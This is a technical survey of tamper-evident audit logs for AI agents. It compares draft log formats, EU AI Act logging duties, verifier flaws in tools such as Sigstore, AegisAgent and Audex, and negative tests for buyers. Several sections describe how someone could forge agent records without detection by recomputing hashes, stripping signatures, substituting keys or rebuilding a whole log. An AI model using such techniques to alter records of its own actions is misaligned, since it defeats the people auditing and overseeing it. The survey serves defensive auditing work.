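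The separate version is "functionally identical", so it fixes only the problem of a replaced script. Four weaknesses remain in the checks that Stone specifies:

- Python's standard library can't check Ed25519 signatures. Without an additional library, the verifier skips the signature and reports success if the hashes agree.
- Signatures are optional, so an editor can delete the signature, as in Agent Audit Trail. The verifier also skips the signature if the public key consists entirely of zeros.
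- The verifier takes the public key from the bundle. Stone acknowledges that nothing in the bundle shows whose key it is, and recommends a separate registry.
- The written steps for checking a signature read the signed hash from the signature file and never compare it with the log. An editor could alter the log, recompute the hashes in it, and leave the original signature file alone. A program that followed only these steps would accept the log even under the right key.

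For the refund log, it matters more that the hashes don't cover a row's inputs, outputs or error message. Each row's hash covers only its number, session, type of action, tool, cost and time, and the previous hash. The reviewer's decision would probably be in the outputs, so an editor could change "denies" to "approves" and every hash and signature would still be correct. A better verifier or a trust anchor wouldn't detect this. Stone left these fields out so that operators could shorten outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. Cardillo achieves the same by hashing the content separately and putting that hash in the chain.

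Stone also claims that storing the JavaScript an agent executed gives "cryptographic proof of exactly what code ran". The format stores the code and its hash among the inputs, so someone editing the log could replace both.

### Three verdicts instead of two

Most of the drafts have no separate result for a check that the verifier couldn't complete. If the auditor doesn't have the public key for a Cardillo file, for example, the signature checks can only pass or fail. Msebenzi requires exactly three verdicts and forbids verifiers to merge them:

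- **VALID** means that every check passed.
- **INVALID** means that the verifier found the key and the record failed against it. The signature might be wrong, or the key might not match the fingerprint in the record.
- **UNVERIFIABLE** means that the verifier couldn't reach an answer, for instance because it couldn't find the key.

Msebenzi distinguishes INVALID from UNVERIFIABLE because the remedies differ. If the key's website is down, the auditor can try again tomorrow, whereas a failed signature needs investigation. A program must still treat both verdicts as failures, so an operator gains nothing by making its key hard to find. If the specified source of keys is unavailable, the verifier must not try a different one. In a manual test against the published keys, Msebenzi's software gave the expected verdict for an intact log, one with an altered fingerprint, and one signed with an unlisted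 key.

Msebenzi uses UNVERIFIABLE for more than missing information. The verdict also covers a broken hash chain, a wrong sequence number and an action that doesn't match its own hash. If someone deletes r2, then r3 is in the wrong position and the verdict is UNVERIFIABLE, just as it would be if a website were down. An auditor who took the word to mean "not enough information" would miss the deletion.

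The verdict can also depend on how a programmer interprets the procedure. Suppose an editor changes only the decision in r2. A verifier that checks all the links before any signatures finds that r3 no longer links to r2, so it stops and reports UNVERIFIABLE. A verifier that finishes each record before starting the next finds the bad signature on r2, so it stops and reports INVALID. If the editor also repairs the link in r3, both verifiers report INVALID, which means that a less thorough forgery can get a milder verdict. Msebenzi allows programs to report a more detailed reason with the verdict, and the auditor should always ask for it.

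Msebenzi warns that VALID doesn't identify the signer unless the auditor supplied a trusted key. A record may include the web address of the operator's keys, but someone who falsifies a log and signs it with a new key can substitute their own address. Msebenzi therefore requires the verifier to report which key it used and where that key came from.

### SCITT and registered records

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) is an IETF architecture in which someone signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which adds it to a log and returns signed proof that it did so. According to Toraman, the IETF published the architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026. Stone's September revision still cites it as a draft. Toraman's profile for using SCITT with agent records is an individual proposal and doesn't share the RFC's status.

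The word "receipt" has two meanings here. Toraman's action receipt is the operator's signed record of what an agent did, while a SCITT receipt is the transparency service's proof that it registered a statement. Toraman makes registration optional, so an operator could truthfully claim that it uses a SCITT profile and has a receipt for every action without having registered any of them. The auditor should ask for the transparency service's proof of registration and find out who runs the service.

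Toraman cautions that registration doesn't by itself rule out a split view, and the profile doesn't specify consistency proofs or monitoring of the log. Farley and Sahu also make outside anchoring optional, in Sahu's case because some deployments have no network connection to an outside service. A log without an anchor can lose its newest records unnoticed, so Farley forbids a verifier from reporting a set of receipts as complete without a signed record count and final hash from outside the chain.

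### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has logging rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Three articles matter most:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
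- **Article 19** requires providers to keep these automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control.
- **Article 26** places the same minimum on deployers, for logs under their control.

None of these articles mentions signatures, hashes or verification by an outsider. An ordinary text file that any administrator could edit might satisfy their wording. Article 21 lets authorities request access to a provider's logs, but access doesn't give them a way to detect changes. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter how the systems work. A regulator might read this requirement as covering the log, but it wouldn't protect against an operator that edits its own records.

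These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk. In that case, these articles won't apply to it, and any duty to keep a log must come from a contract or another law.

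Claims that a log format complies with the Act need checking against the Act's text. Sharif's draft, dated three weeks after the amendment took effect, still gives August 2026 as the date for high-risk logging. It also cites Article 12 as requiring conformity with recognised standards, which the adopted text does not require. It treats a list of compulsory contents, such as the period of each use, as applying to every high-risk system, when the list covers only remote biometric identification. Stone claims that AIVS satisfies the content requirements of Article 19, but that article mainly concerns who keeps logs and for how long, and a file format can't ensure that logs are kept.

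Sahu writes that a format that only its author can check cannot satisfy the Act. These articles don't contain that rule, though it would be a sensible one.

### Technical standards and the AI identity draft

Standards could fill in what the Act leaves open. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal for this purpose, authorities presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard closest to Article 12 is prEN 18229-1, which deals with logging, transparency and human oversight. The prefix "prEN" means it is a draft, so following it doesn't create this presumption. Sharif claims that hash chaining meets the standard's requirements for the integrity of records. Even if that is right, an unsigned chain doesn't prove that nobody has changed a log.

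ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. Sharif describes it as covering the life cycle of AI systems, which is the subject of another standard, ISO/IEC 5338. Sahu describes it as an information model, which sets out what kinds of information logs contain, and says it doesn't prescribe a shared record format with integrity protection. The auditor could therefore learn something about a log's contents from its conformity with the standard, but she wouldn't get a signature to check.

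An IETF working-group draft on AI identity management goes further and requires tamper evidence. A working-group draft carries more weight than an individual one because a group has taken on developing it, but it still isn't a finished standard. The value of the requirement depends on what "tamper-evident" means. Stone and Sharif both use the term for hash chains without signatures, whereas Msebenzi uses it for signed chains. If the shop promises its customers a tamper-evident log, the contract should specify who signs the log, how the customer gets the key, and which outside party receives the checkpoints.

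## Verifiers that reported success without a sound check

A well-designed format doesn't help an auditor whose verifier skips a check or ignores its result. Several agent logging tools have had verifiers like this, and some still do. Most of these errors resemble older ones in software for logins, code signing and system logs, which researchers have had longer to examine.

### Stored hashes that nobody recomputed

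Asqav keeps a hash-chained record of the signatures it makes for AI agents. Marques reports in *Per-agent hash chain, with a verifier that re-derives* that the chain had run for months before its developers found two faults. Each row stored its own hash and a copy of the previous row's hash. The verifier compared each copy with the hash stored in the previous row but never computed a hash from a row's contents.

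The table applies the old check and its replacement to the refund log.

| What someone changes | Old check | Check that recomputes each hash |
|---|---|---|
| r2 only | Passes | Fails at r2 |
| r2 and its own hash | Fails at r3 | Fails at r3 |
| r2, its own hash, and r3's copy of that hash | Passes | Fails at r3 |
| r2 and every hash that depends on it | Passes | Passes |

As the first line of the table shows, someone could change r2, leave every hash alone, and still pass the old check. This is a worse problem than the missed edit Marques describes, which also rewrites the row's own hash. By itself, that edit breaks the link from the next row, so the old check would have missed it only in the newest row.

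The developers found the fault when they audited Asqav against an older project, and they fixed it by recomputing each hash from the row's contents. They also fixed a source of false alarms. All customers had shared one chain, so a clean-up job that deleted one customer's row could make another customer's log look broken. Two records written at the same moment could link to the same predecessor, and the verifier then flagged the second. New records now link only to earlier records of the same agent. The verifier labels the old links between agents `legacy_global` and no longer treats them as broken. An auditor should ask how the verifier recognises an old link, because a forger could try to get the same exemption for an altered record.

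Recomputing hashes doesn't help with the last line of the table. TYPO3's *ADR-023* (2026), a design decision about another audit log, records that a security review found this weakness in a plain SHA-256 chain, because anyone with database access could recompute it. The project decided to replace the hashes with HMACs, which an outside auditor can't check.

### "Verified" without a valid signature

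AegisAgent produces a hash-chained receipt for each action an agent takes, and signing the receipts is optional. According to AegisAgent's *Runbook*, the check on a single receipt returns two fields. `verified` is true if the recomputed hash matches the stored one. `signature_verified` gives the result of the signature check, or null if the operator never set up signing, and it never affects `verified`. AegisAgent specifies a plain SHA-256 hash of the receipt's own fields, so anyone who edits a receipt can recompute the hash and get `"verified": true`.

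The runbook's advice makes this worse in two situations:

- If the hash matches but the signature doesn't, staff are told that the content is intact and that they should look for a change of signing key. A forger without the key who edits a receipt and recomputes its hash would produce the same result.
- If every receipt passes on its own but the chain fails, the runbook suggests that someone dropped or reordered a receipt "rather than edited" one. Editing r2 and recomputing only its own hash also produces this result, because r3 still contains the old hash of r2.

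AegisAgent's chain check also returns `"verified": true` for an empty list. The runbook warns about this, but a script that reads only the result would report success if a failed download produced an empty list.

SBO3L decides whether agents' requests comply with a policy. Its *Hash-chained audit log* describes two ways to check the log: a structural mode, which checks only the hash links, and a strict mode, which also checks the signatures. It recommends strict mode for compliance audits but also claims that the log's integrity can be verified without signatures, citing as evidence that structural mode catches a changed byte. However, structural mode misses the change if no event follows the altered one, or if a forger recomputes the later links.

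SBO3L uses "structural" even more narrowly for its capsules, the portable files that contain an exported part of the log. Structural verification of a capsule does not check signatures or the links between events, and it does not recompute the request hash. An auditor who hears that a capsule passed should ask which command the operator ran.

VERDICT, in which an AI agent investigates evidence such as disk images, has a similar problem with its overall result. It gives each investigation a manifest containing a Merkle root, a list of hashes and a signature. VERDICT's *Cryptographic Chain of Custody* explains that the `overall` field depends on whether a signature is present, so that sample runs can pass with a stub, a placeholder signature that contains no cryptography. A separate field, `signature_verified`, is never true for a stub, but the documentation's sample of a successful result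 omits it.

If VERDICT's signing service fails, the program falls back to a local key, then to a stub, and records the reason in the manifest. This is sensible while the agent is working, because it keeps a signing fault from crashing the investigation. But `overall` can still be true, so an auditor can see the same headline result for an unsigned run as for one with a sound signature.

Audex's *integrity.rs*, part of the tryaudex library, checks a log in which each line has an HMAC tag. To support logs written before tags were introduced, it counts lines without tags as "unsigned" and doesn't treat them as errors. If someone alters a line and strips the tags from that line onward, the verifier has no tags to check there and still reports the log as valid, though its result includes the number of unsigned lines.

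A later change to Audex widened this gap. The verifier used to count a garbled tag as tampering. A developer decided that this cluttered the error messages, so the code now treats a garbled tag as missing, and a missing tag isn't an error.

All these tools let a log pass without a valid signature or tag because some genuine logs don't have one. The replay procedure of Stella Ops, a system that records security verdicts on software, ends with a similar step, "Verify signature if present".

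### Keys that protect nothing

If operators haven't set their own key, Audex warns them that it is using a default key from its source code, so anyone who has read the code can forge a valid log. Docs.rs' *Module integrity*, the generated documentation for the same code, also describes the default key as publicly known.

The warning now appears to be out of date, because the developers have fixed the fault. When the operator hasn't set a key, the published code derives one from a secret stored on that machine. So an auditor who copies the log to her own computer and runs the verifier there will get a different key, and the program will report every tagged line in a genuine log as possible tampering.

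tsafe's *audit.rs*, from a program that stores secrets, goes further in the same direction. It generates a new HMAC key for each session and doesn't keep it, so it can detect changes only within that session. An auditor who arrives a month later has tags that nobody can check.

By default, VERDICT signs with a local Ed25519 key, and its verifier takes the public key from the manifest. Anyone could alter the log, rebuild the manifest and sign it with a new key, and `signature_verified` would still be true. The documentation presents the verifier's check as suitable for a third party with "zero trust in the agent", but acknowledges that a local key doesn't establish anyone's identity.

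SBO3L uses the same design more carefully. According to the source code of its bundle verifier, a successful check means only that the signatures are valid under the two public keys in the bundle, and the reader must decide whether to trust those keys. But the `verify` function accepts only the bundle, so the reader has to compare the keys with trusted copies separately, a step that a hurried reader may skip. Bernstein's function for checking signed audit envelopes avoids this problem by requiring the caller to supply the trusted key.

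### Algorithms and signatures that a verifier should refuse

JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) are small signed files that websites use to recognise a logged-in user. Each token names its own signature algorithm, and the standard allows the name "none". CyberCX explains that this option is for situations where a signature isn't suitable, such as communication between servers that already trust each other. The researcher Tim McLean reported on the blog of the login company Auth0 (2015) that many JWT libraries had the same two flaws. They accepted a token marked "none" as validly signed, so anyone could write a token that identified them as an administrator. They could also confuse public keys with HMAC secrets, which an auditor avoids by storing the algorithm with the trusted key.

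Some libraries were fixed sooner than others. Threatpost reported that Auth0 fixed its own library in version 4.2.2 and that the Python library PyJWT added a list of permitted algorithms in version 1.0.0. A 1 April message in Openwall's mailing-list archive (2015) listed two other libraries as possibly unpatched. Snyk's *Authentication Bypass Affecting jsjws package* (2016) dates the disclosure of the same flaw in another library to March 2016, a year after McLean's report. CyberCX later found a very similar flaw in one of Auth0's services, even though Auth0's blog had carried the original warning.

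Java had a worse failure, because its verifier could accept a false signature even with the right key and algorithm. Neil Madden, then at the software company ForgeRock, discovered the fault, known as CVE-2022-21449, in Java's code for ECDSA, another common signature scheme. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The verifier has the public key Q, a fixed point G, and a number z computed from the message's hash. It calculates:

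```
u1 = z / s    (mod N)
u2 = r / s    (mod N)
P  = [u1]G + [u2]Q
```

Here N is a fixed prime number. The signature is valid if the horizontal coordinate of P equals r. The verifier must first reject the signature unless r and s are both between 1 and N − 1, but Java left out that check. If r and s are both zero, dividing by s is undefined, but Java's division returned zero. That made u1 and u2 zero and P the zero point, whose horizontal coordinate Java represented as 0, which equals r. Java therefore accepted a signature made of zeros for every message under every key.

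The fault appeared in Java 15, when developers rewrote the ECDSA code in another programming language, and Oracle fixed it in April 2022. Someone who audited an ECDSA-signed log with an affected version could have followed every step correctly and still accepted a forgery. Checking the log again with a program that used a different cryptographic library could have exposed the forgery.

### A valid signature on something else

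A verifier can check a genuine signature and then act on data that the signature doesn't cover. The classic example is signature wrapping in SAML, a standard in which an organisation's login service sends a website a signed XML message about a user. The signature refers to one element of the message by an identifier, and the verifier checks that element. If an attacker adds a second, unsigned element, the website may read the user's name from that one instead. Juraj Somorovsky and colleagues tested 14 SAML systems in 2012 and found that 11 were vulnerable to this attack.

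The verifier can prevent this by passing on only the element it checked. That is harder if two parsers read the same message differently. In March 2025, GitHub reported that the library ruby-saml used two XML parsers in a single signature check, and that an attacker could write a message in which each parser found a different element. An attacker who had one valid signature from the login service could then log in as somebody else. The maintainers fixed the two resulting flaws, CVE-2025-25291 and CVE-2025-25292, in version 1.18.0.

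A verifier can make the same mistake with a summary placed above the signed records in an export. SBO3L's bundle verifier avoids this by recomputing the summary from the signed receipt and the chain, and rejecting the bundle if any field differs.

Two advisories from 2026 describe the problem in Sigstore, the public signing service. Sigstore users often sign attestations, which are statements about a particular file, such as who built it. OSV's *GHSA-mhg6-2q2v-9h2c* (2026) explains that Sigstore's Ruby library compared the file's hash with the one in the attestation, but the function that called this check ignored the result and returned success. An attacker could therefore take a genuine attestation for one file and present it with another. Of the twelve checks in that function, this was the only one whose failure had no effect. Version 0.2.3 fixes the flaw, and earlier versions have no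 workaround.

The other flaw was in Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing and verifying software. Sigstore records signatures in a public log called Rekor so that key owners can notice signatures they didn't make. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22703*, Cosign could accept a bundle whose Rekor entry was genuine but concerned a different file, signature and key. An attacker who had already stolen a key could use this to hide a signature from the key's owner. The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4. An auditor who relies on a witness or a timestamp can make the same mistake if she checks that the signature on the statement is valid but not that the statement contains the head of her log.

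### Conditions that the verifier ignored

Users often set extra conditions, such as a required signer or a minimum number of witnesses. Five more Sigstore advisories from 2026 concern conditions that the software accepted but didn't enforce correctly.

| Software | What the user could reasonably expect | What happened | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosign | An attestation of the wrong type, or an unreadable one, would fail | It could get "Verified OK" | 2.6.3 and 3.0.6 |
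| sigstore-js | The signer's certificate would have to contain certain fields | The library discarded the requirement | 4.1.1 |
| sigstore-js | The signing time would come from protected data | The library trusted a time that the proof didn't cover | 3.1.1 of its verification package |
| sigstore-go | Several independent logs would have to vouch for a signature | One compromised log could count more than once | 1.2.0 |
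| sigstore-go | An expired key would fail | The library didn't compare the signing time with the key's dates | 1.2.1 |

The Cosign flaw, described in OSV's *GHSA-w6c6-c85g-mmv6* (2026), affected only users who hadn't turned on an option for checking an attestation's claims. In the second case, OSV's *CVE-2026-48815* (2026) notes that the documentation listed the missing condition as a supported option, so users would have had no reason to doubt that it worked.

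The time in the third case determines whether a certificate was valid at signing. OSV's *CVE-2026-48816* (2026) warns that someone who supplied the bundle could influence that result.

The error in the fourth case would defeat a rule that t of n witnesses must sign. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) explains that the library counted log entries or validation paths instead of the organisations behind them. A program that checks co-signed heads could make the same error by counting three signatures from one witness as three witnesses.

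The last case affected keys that an organisation manages itself, without certificates. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-54787* includes a test that signs a bundle when the trusted key isn't valid. Verification should fail, but the old version accepts the bundle. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at only 3.1 out of 10, but the risk is greater for an operator whose old keys are still in backups.

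### The dispute over sealed logs in journald

journald, the logging program in systemd, runs on many Linux computers. It can seal its log with forward security, to protect old entries after a break-in. In 2023, Felix Dörre and Astrid Ottenhues showed that this protection could fail. An intruder could change past entries in a sealed file and adjust the file so that journald's verification command found no error. An intruder could also cut off part of the log and resume sealing without an error. A third flaw could hide sealed messages from some views of the log.

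Dörre and Ottenhues attributed the flaws to a mismatch between what the cryptographic scheme assumes and how journald uses it. The keys changed as they should, but the verifier didn't enforce everything the scheme required.

According to the entries in the public vulnerability database, the maintainers replied that none of the findings was a security vulnerability. The entries don't give their reasons. The maintainers may have seen sealing as a modest extra, but the first two flaws defeat its purpose. An auditor who depends on sealed journals should obtain copies that left the machine before the suspected intrusion.

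### How common are these errors?

Case reports show that some released verifiers contain these errors, and often how the errors got there. They can't show what share of verifiers is faulty, because advisories cover only the checks that fail. Sigstore has seven advisories in this section and most of the agent tools have none, but that could be because more people examine Sigstore. Marques disclosed Asqav's fault voluntarily, and a less candid developer could have fixed it without telling anyone.

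Dörre and Ottenhues demonstrated their attacks on working software, but the evidence for weaknesses in AegisAgent, SBO3L, VERDICT and Audex comes from their documentation or code. Some of these weaknesses are design choices that the developers explained. None of the documents on these tools reports a real forgery. Testing the verifier on offer is more useful to a buyer than estimating how many others are faulty.

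### Negative tests for a buyer

A negative test gives a verifier a file it should reject. The buyer needs one genuine signed export and its trust anchor, and some tests also require a second export or the vendor's help with a test key. Each test starts from a fresh copy of the genuine export.

| What to change or try | Right result | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Change the decision in r2 and nothing else | Reject | The verifier doesn't recompute hashes |
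| Change r2, recompute all the hashes, and keep the old signature | Reject | The overall result ignores the signature |
| Do the same, but delete every signature and tag, or garble them | Reject | A missing signature counts as a pass |
| Do the same, but sign with a new key and put that key in the file | Reject | The verifier trusts a key from the export |
| Change only the last record | Reject | Nothing covers the newest record |
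| Set the algorithm to "none", or replace the signature with zeros | Reject | The verifier accepts meaningless signatures |
| Attach the signature from a different genuine export | Reject | The signature isn't tied to this log |
| Change the summary but not the records | Reject, or mark the summary as unprotected | The verifier checks one thing and displays another |
| Add a second r2, or an extra file that the signature doesn't cover | Reject | Unsigned material passes along with signed material |
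| Supply an empty log | No pass | Success means only that no error occurred |
| Demand something impossible, such as a signer who doesn't exist | Reject | The verifier ignores its own options |
| Use an expired key, or one witness's signature twice | Reject | The verifier doesn't enforce dates or count witnesses properly |

A buyer can also test a tool that uses MACs by installing it on two machines without setting a key, writing a log on the first, and checking it on the second. If the log passes, every downloaded copy probably has the same built-in key.

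The buyer should first confirm that the verifier accepts the untouched export on a machine that has never held the original log. Otherwise, a program that rejects everything would get a perfect score on altered files. The buyer should also check the reason for each rejection, because a stray comma may make a file fail before the verifier reaches the check being tested. SBO3L's own tests handle this well. Each one alters a single part of a valid bundle and requires the expected kind of error, such as an invalid receipt signature.

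Some vendors' tests are too easy to pass. VERDICT's developers run a negative test on every build that overwrites the manifest's Merkle root with a meaningless value. The verifier rejects the manifest because the root no longer matches the hashes below it, but a forger would recompute the root to match. The test would be stronger if it also rebuilt the manifest around an altered record and replaced the signature with a stub.

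Verifiers are easier to test when they report each check separately. The receipt verifier in Microsoft's toolkit prints separate results for each receipt's chain, content hash and signature. NVIDIA describes a verifier for deployment files that rejects any file or folder not in the inventory, which is the right behaviour for the test with extra material. *Why OpenWorkProof returns UNKNOWN for a signed SOC review* (dengyier, 2026) describes a verifier that can also return "UNKNOWN", even for a signed security review.

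Buyers should check the value their own software will act on, which may be a single field or the program's exit code, because a script that reads only `overall` or `verified` will miss a warning on the screen. Buyers should also keep the test files and rerun them after every update, since a small change, such as Audex's new treatment of garbled tags, can turn a rejection into a pass.

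## Tampering tests on agent logging systems

Several developers have published negative tests of their own agent logging systems, and their verifiers rejected nearly every altered log. In most trials, however, the simulated forger had no secret key, so any correctly written verifier would have rejected the altered log. The trials were more informative when the developers moved genuine evidence to the wrong place, rebuilt a whole log, or gave the forger a key.

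### Altering records without the key

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, describes a record for the moment when an agent has halted and a person must decide whether it may continue. The record, called an Accountability Proof Block, combines the system's evidence about the halt with the person's decision, and the person signs both with Ed25519. The software stores the blocks in a log and computes an HMAC for each entry with a secret key K:

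```
entry_hmac = HMAC-SHA256(K, sequence number || block || previous entry_hmac)
```

For the tampering test, Fernandez made logs of ten entries and altered them in five ways:

- changing a value in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing an entry's HMAC with random digits
- forging the first entry's HMAC and copying it into the second entry, so that the two still appear to be linked

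Fernandez ran 100 trials of each of five types of alteration, and the verifier detected all 500 alterations. The forger could edit the file but did not have the key K. None of the trials removed the newest entry, a deletion that a verifier can't detect from the chain alone.

An outside auditor could check the Ed25519 signature on each block of this log, but she would need K to detect deleted or reordered blocks.

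Fernandez tested the signatures separately, with nine attacks on each of 200 blocks. Five attacks changed a field in the system's evidence, two forged the signature, one changed the signer's name, and one presented a genuine block 360 seconds after its creation, when the time limit was 300. The verifier rejected all 1,800 attempts. But Fernandez never changed the decision itself, the equivalent of turning "denies" into "approves" in r2. The signature covers the decision, so the verifier should catch this change too, but it is the one a forger would be most likely to try. The 300-second limit is also a problem for audits, because the verifier would reject every block in a log that an auditor opened the next day.

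*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) reports a much larger test, on chains in which one company's agent passes work to another's. Each company signs a record that contains a hash of its agent's output and a reference to the parent, which is the record of the agent that delegated the task. Liu and Yu tried four kinds of alteration on three record formats: inserting a record with a false parent, removing a middle record and joining the rest, moving a record to another chain, and revising a record after others had referred to it. They also tested a limit on how many tasks one parent may delegate.

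Liu and Yu ran 1,000 trials for each combination of format and alteration. They first checked only the links between records, then repeated the four alterations with a verifier that also checked each record's signature, output hash and expiry date. The verifiers accepted no altered chain in 27,000 trials. If a verifier crashed unexpectedly, the experiment stopped, so a crash couldn't count as a detection.

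Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that NovaFabric's verifier rejected all three classes of tampering in its evaluation. The evaluation also revealed six defects in the system and its test data. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew a measurement of how reliably NovaFabric removes secrets because one of these defects had invalidated it.

### Genuine evidence in the wrong place

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* tests a made-up healthcare workflow. A family doctor's agent refers a patient, a consultant's agent orders an MRI, a laboratory's agent returns the result, and another agent submits an insurance claim. For each message, the system stores a bundle containing the message, the sender's signature, a Merkle inclusion proof and a signed checkpoint. A policy profile sets which additional checks the verifier runs, such as whether the sender had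 authority to act for someone else.

The study began with 17 alterations, such as a changed message, a corrupted signature and a missing witness statement. The forger had no signing keys. With every check turned on, the verifier rejected all 17.

The next tests put undamaged evidence in the wrong context. For example, the tester supplied a result from another patient's case, or a witness's signature on a different checkpoint. The verifier rejected 240 of 250 substitutions. The other ten involved proof of the sender's authority, and the tester had expected them to pass because the profile used doesn't check authority.

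Another substitution exposed a fault in the verifier. A claim referred to one MRI result, and the tester put a different valid result for the same case and examination where the verifier looked for it. The verifier accepted the wrong result in all 50 trials with a later result and in another 50 with an earlier one. It had checked that the result was genuine and concerned the right examination, but not that it was the one the claim referred to. In the refund case, if the reviewer had first approved the refund and then refused it, a verifier with this fault could accept the old approval in place of r2.

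The corrected verifier requires each claim to contain a signed reference to the earlier evidence. The reference specifies the message's hash, the sender's key, the message's position in the log and the checkpoint. The study ran the old and new verifiers on the same test files:

| Evidence supplied with the claim | Baseline verifier | Corrected verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The right result | Accepted 350 of 350 | Accepted 350 of 350 |
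| An earlier result for the same examination | Accepted 50 of 50 | Rejected all |
| A later result for the same examination | Accepted 50 of 50 | Rejected all |
| The same message, logged at a different position | Accepted 50 of 50 | Rejected all |
| The wrong evidence, with its unsigned labels changed | Accepted 50 of 50 | Rejected all |
| A claim in the old format, with no signed reference | Accepted 50 of 50 | Rejected all |

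The baseline accepted 200 wrong references and 50 claims with no signed reference. Each group of 50 came from ten invented cases tested under five profiles, so these figures don't estimate how often the fault would matter in practice. The substituted evidence was properly signed, so missing signatures didn't cause the fault. The study doesn't count what the verifier accepted before a separate correction made the sender's signature compulsory.

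The original 17 tests couldn't have found this fault because each one damaged or removed something. Three of them changed an unsigned label on the earlier evidence (its action, case or examination) so that the label no longer matched the claim, but a forger would change a label to make it match.

Fernandez tested whether genuine evidence could be reused by submitting one valid block 1,000 times within the time limit. A verifier that kept no record of earlier blocks accepted it every time, while one that stored each block's identifier accepted it only once. An auditor's program needs a similar check for repeats, or a single genuine approval could appear to authorise several payments.

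The messaging study also tested its verifier on 400 malformed inputs, such as broken JSON and fields of the wrong type. The verifier rejected 120 and crashed on the other 280. After a repair, it rejected all 400. The crashes didn't mark any input as valid, but a program that checks only for the word "reject" might continue after a crash.

### Rebuilding a whole log

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much each layer of protection contributes. Their system records every tool call in a hash chain, puts each batch of 100 events into a Merkle tree, and posts a hash that depends on the tree's root to a blockchain. They added these layers one at a time and tried four kinds of attack at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The table shows how many attacks each version detected.

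| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap events | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Present a second version of the history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, where no later event could expose the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues report a 90% detection rate, but that figure depends on which positions they tested. If they had tested all 10,000 positions, the chain would have detected 99.99% of the edits.

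The Merkle trees caught changes to the last event because the system had already stored that event's hash in a completed tree. A log of 10,000 events divides exactly into batches of 100, but if a log stops partway through a batch, its newest events may not yet be in any tree.

In the first three rows, the forger leaves the later hashes unchanged. But Bindschaedler and colleagues aimed to resist an adversary who has taken over the machine that writes the log. Neither the chain nor the trees use a key, so such an adversary could rebuild both.

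The last row of the table is closest to that attack. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a second recorder to write a different history from a chosen point onwards, which produced a complete log with correct hashes. The chain and the trees therefore showed no errors, and the verifier detected the false version only by comparing it with the values on the blockchain. Someone who changed r2 and rebuilt the rest of the refund log would produce the same kind of file, so an auditor should give this row more weight than the other three.

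### Giving the forger a key

Fernandez also tested a rule that two people must sign each decision. In 1,000 trials, the forger had one person's real key and forged the other's signature. In another 1,000, the forger signed twice with the one real key. The verifier rejected every attempt. Requiring a second signature protects against an operator only if the operator can't use both keys.

In another test, Fernandez registered the wrong public key for one person and then submitted 1,000 blocks that this person had genuinely signed. The verifier rejected them all, which Fernandez presents as a zero rate of false acceptance after a key substitution. But someone who substitutes a public key has the matching private key and will use it to sign forged blocks, which the verifier would accept. The test shows that a corrupted list of keys makes genuine records fail, but it does not cover the forgery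 that the substitution makes possible.

Liu and Yu considered a thief who has stolen the key of a company whose agents receive work from others. The thief wants to falsely claim that another company delegated a task. In the simplest of their three formats, the receiving company puts a hash of the delegating company's record into its own record and signs the result. The second format uses a Merkle root over all the earlier records. In both, the thief can compute the hash from public records and sign the false claim. The third format also requires the delegating company to sign a statement about that particular task, and the thief can't produce this signature.

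Liu and Yu proved the difference mathematically, assuming nobody can forge the signatures or find a hash collision. They also tried the attack in a working system with a local language model and a live tool. The simplest format accepted the false claim and the co-signed format rejected it. The disadvantage of co-signing is that the delegating company's signing service has to be online when its agent hands over the task.

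The protection fails if the forger has both companies' keys. None of the formats stops a company from rewriting a run of its own latest records, and neither does the refund log.

The messaging study ran 700 checks on receipts with valid signatures but the wrong contents, such as a different message or policy. Its verifier rejected every receipt for the expected reason. These checks test whether a verifier compares a signed statement with the event in dispute, which some of Sigstore's tools had failed to do.

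### Time and storage

The published overhead is small for systems that only write and sign records, and larger for a verifier that has to check a long log.

| Task | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Record one event with a hash chain, Merkle trees and a signed blockchain transaction (Agent Flight Recorder) | Median 47.6 microseconds, against 20.3 for a plain log | 512 bytes per event, against 272 |
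| Co-sign a delegated task and verify it, on three cloud machines (Liu and Yu) | Average 3.7 milliseconds to sign and 5.0 to verify | 2,096 bytes per task, measured in a separate local test |
| Verify an insurance claim with every check on (messaging study) | Median 930 milliseconds | 12,051 bytes for the claim and the result it relies on, plus a shared checkpoint log of 1.29 MB |

Fernandez gives no figures for time or storage. NovaFabric's evaluation measured how quickly a central service could collect records from 314 machines. The service lost no records, but it handled at most 61.6 requests per second, and the slowest 1% of requests took 26.8 seconds or more.

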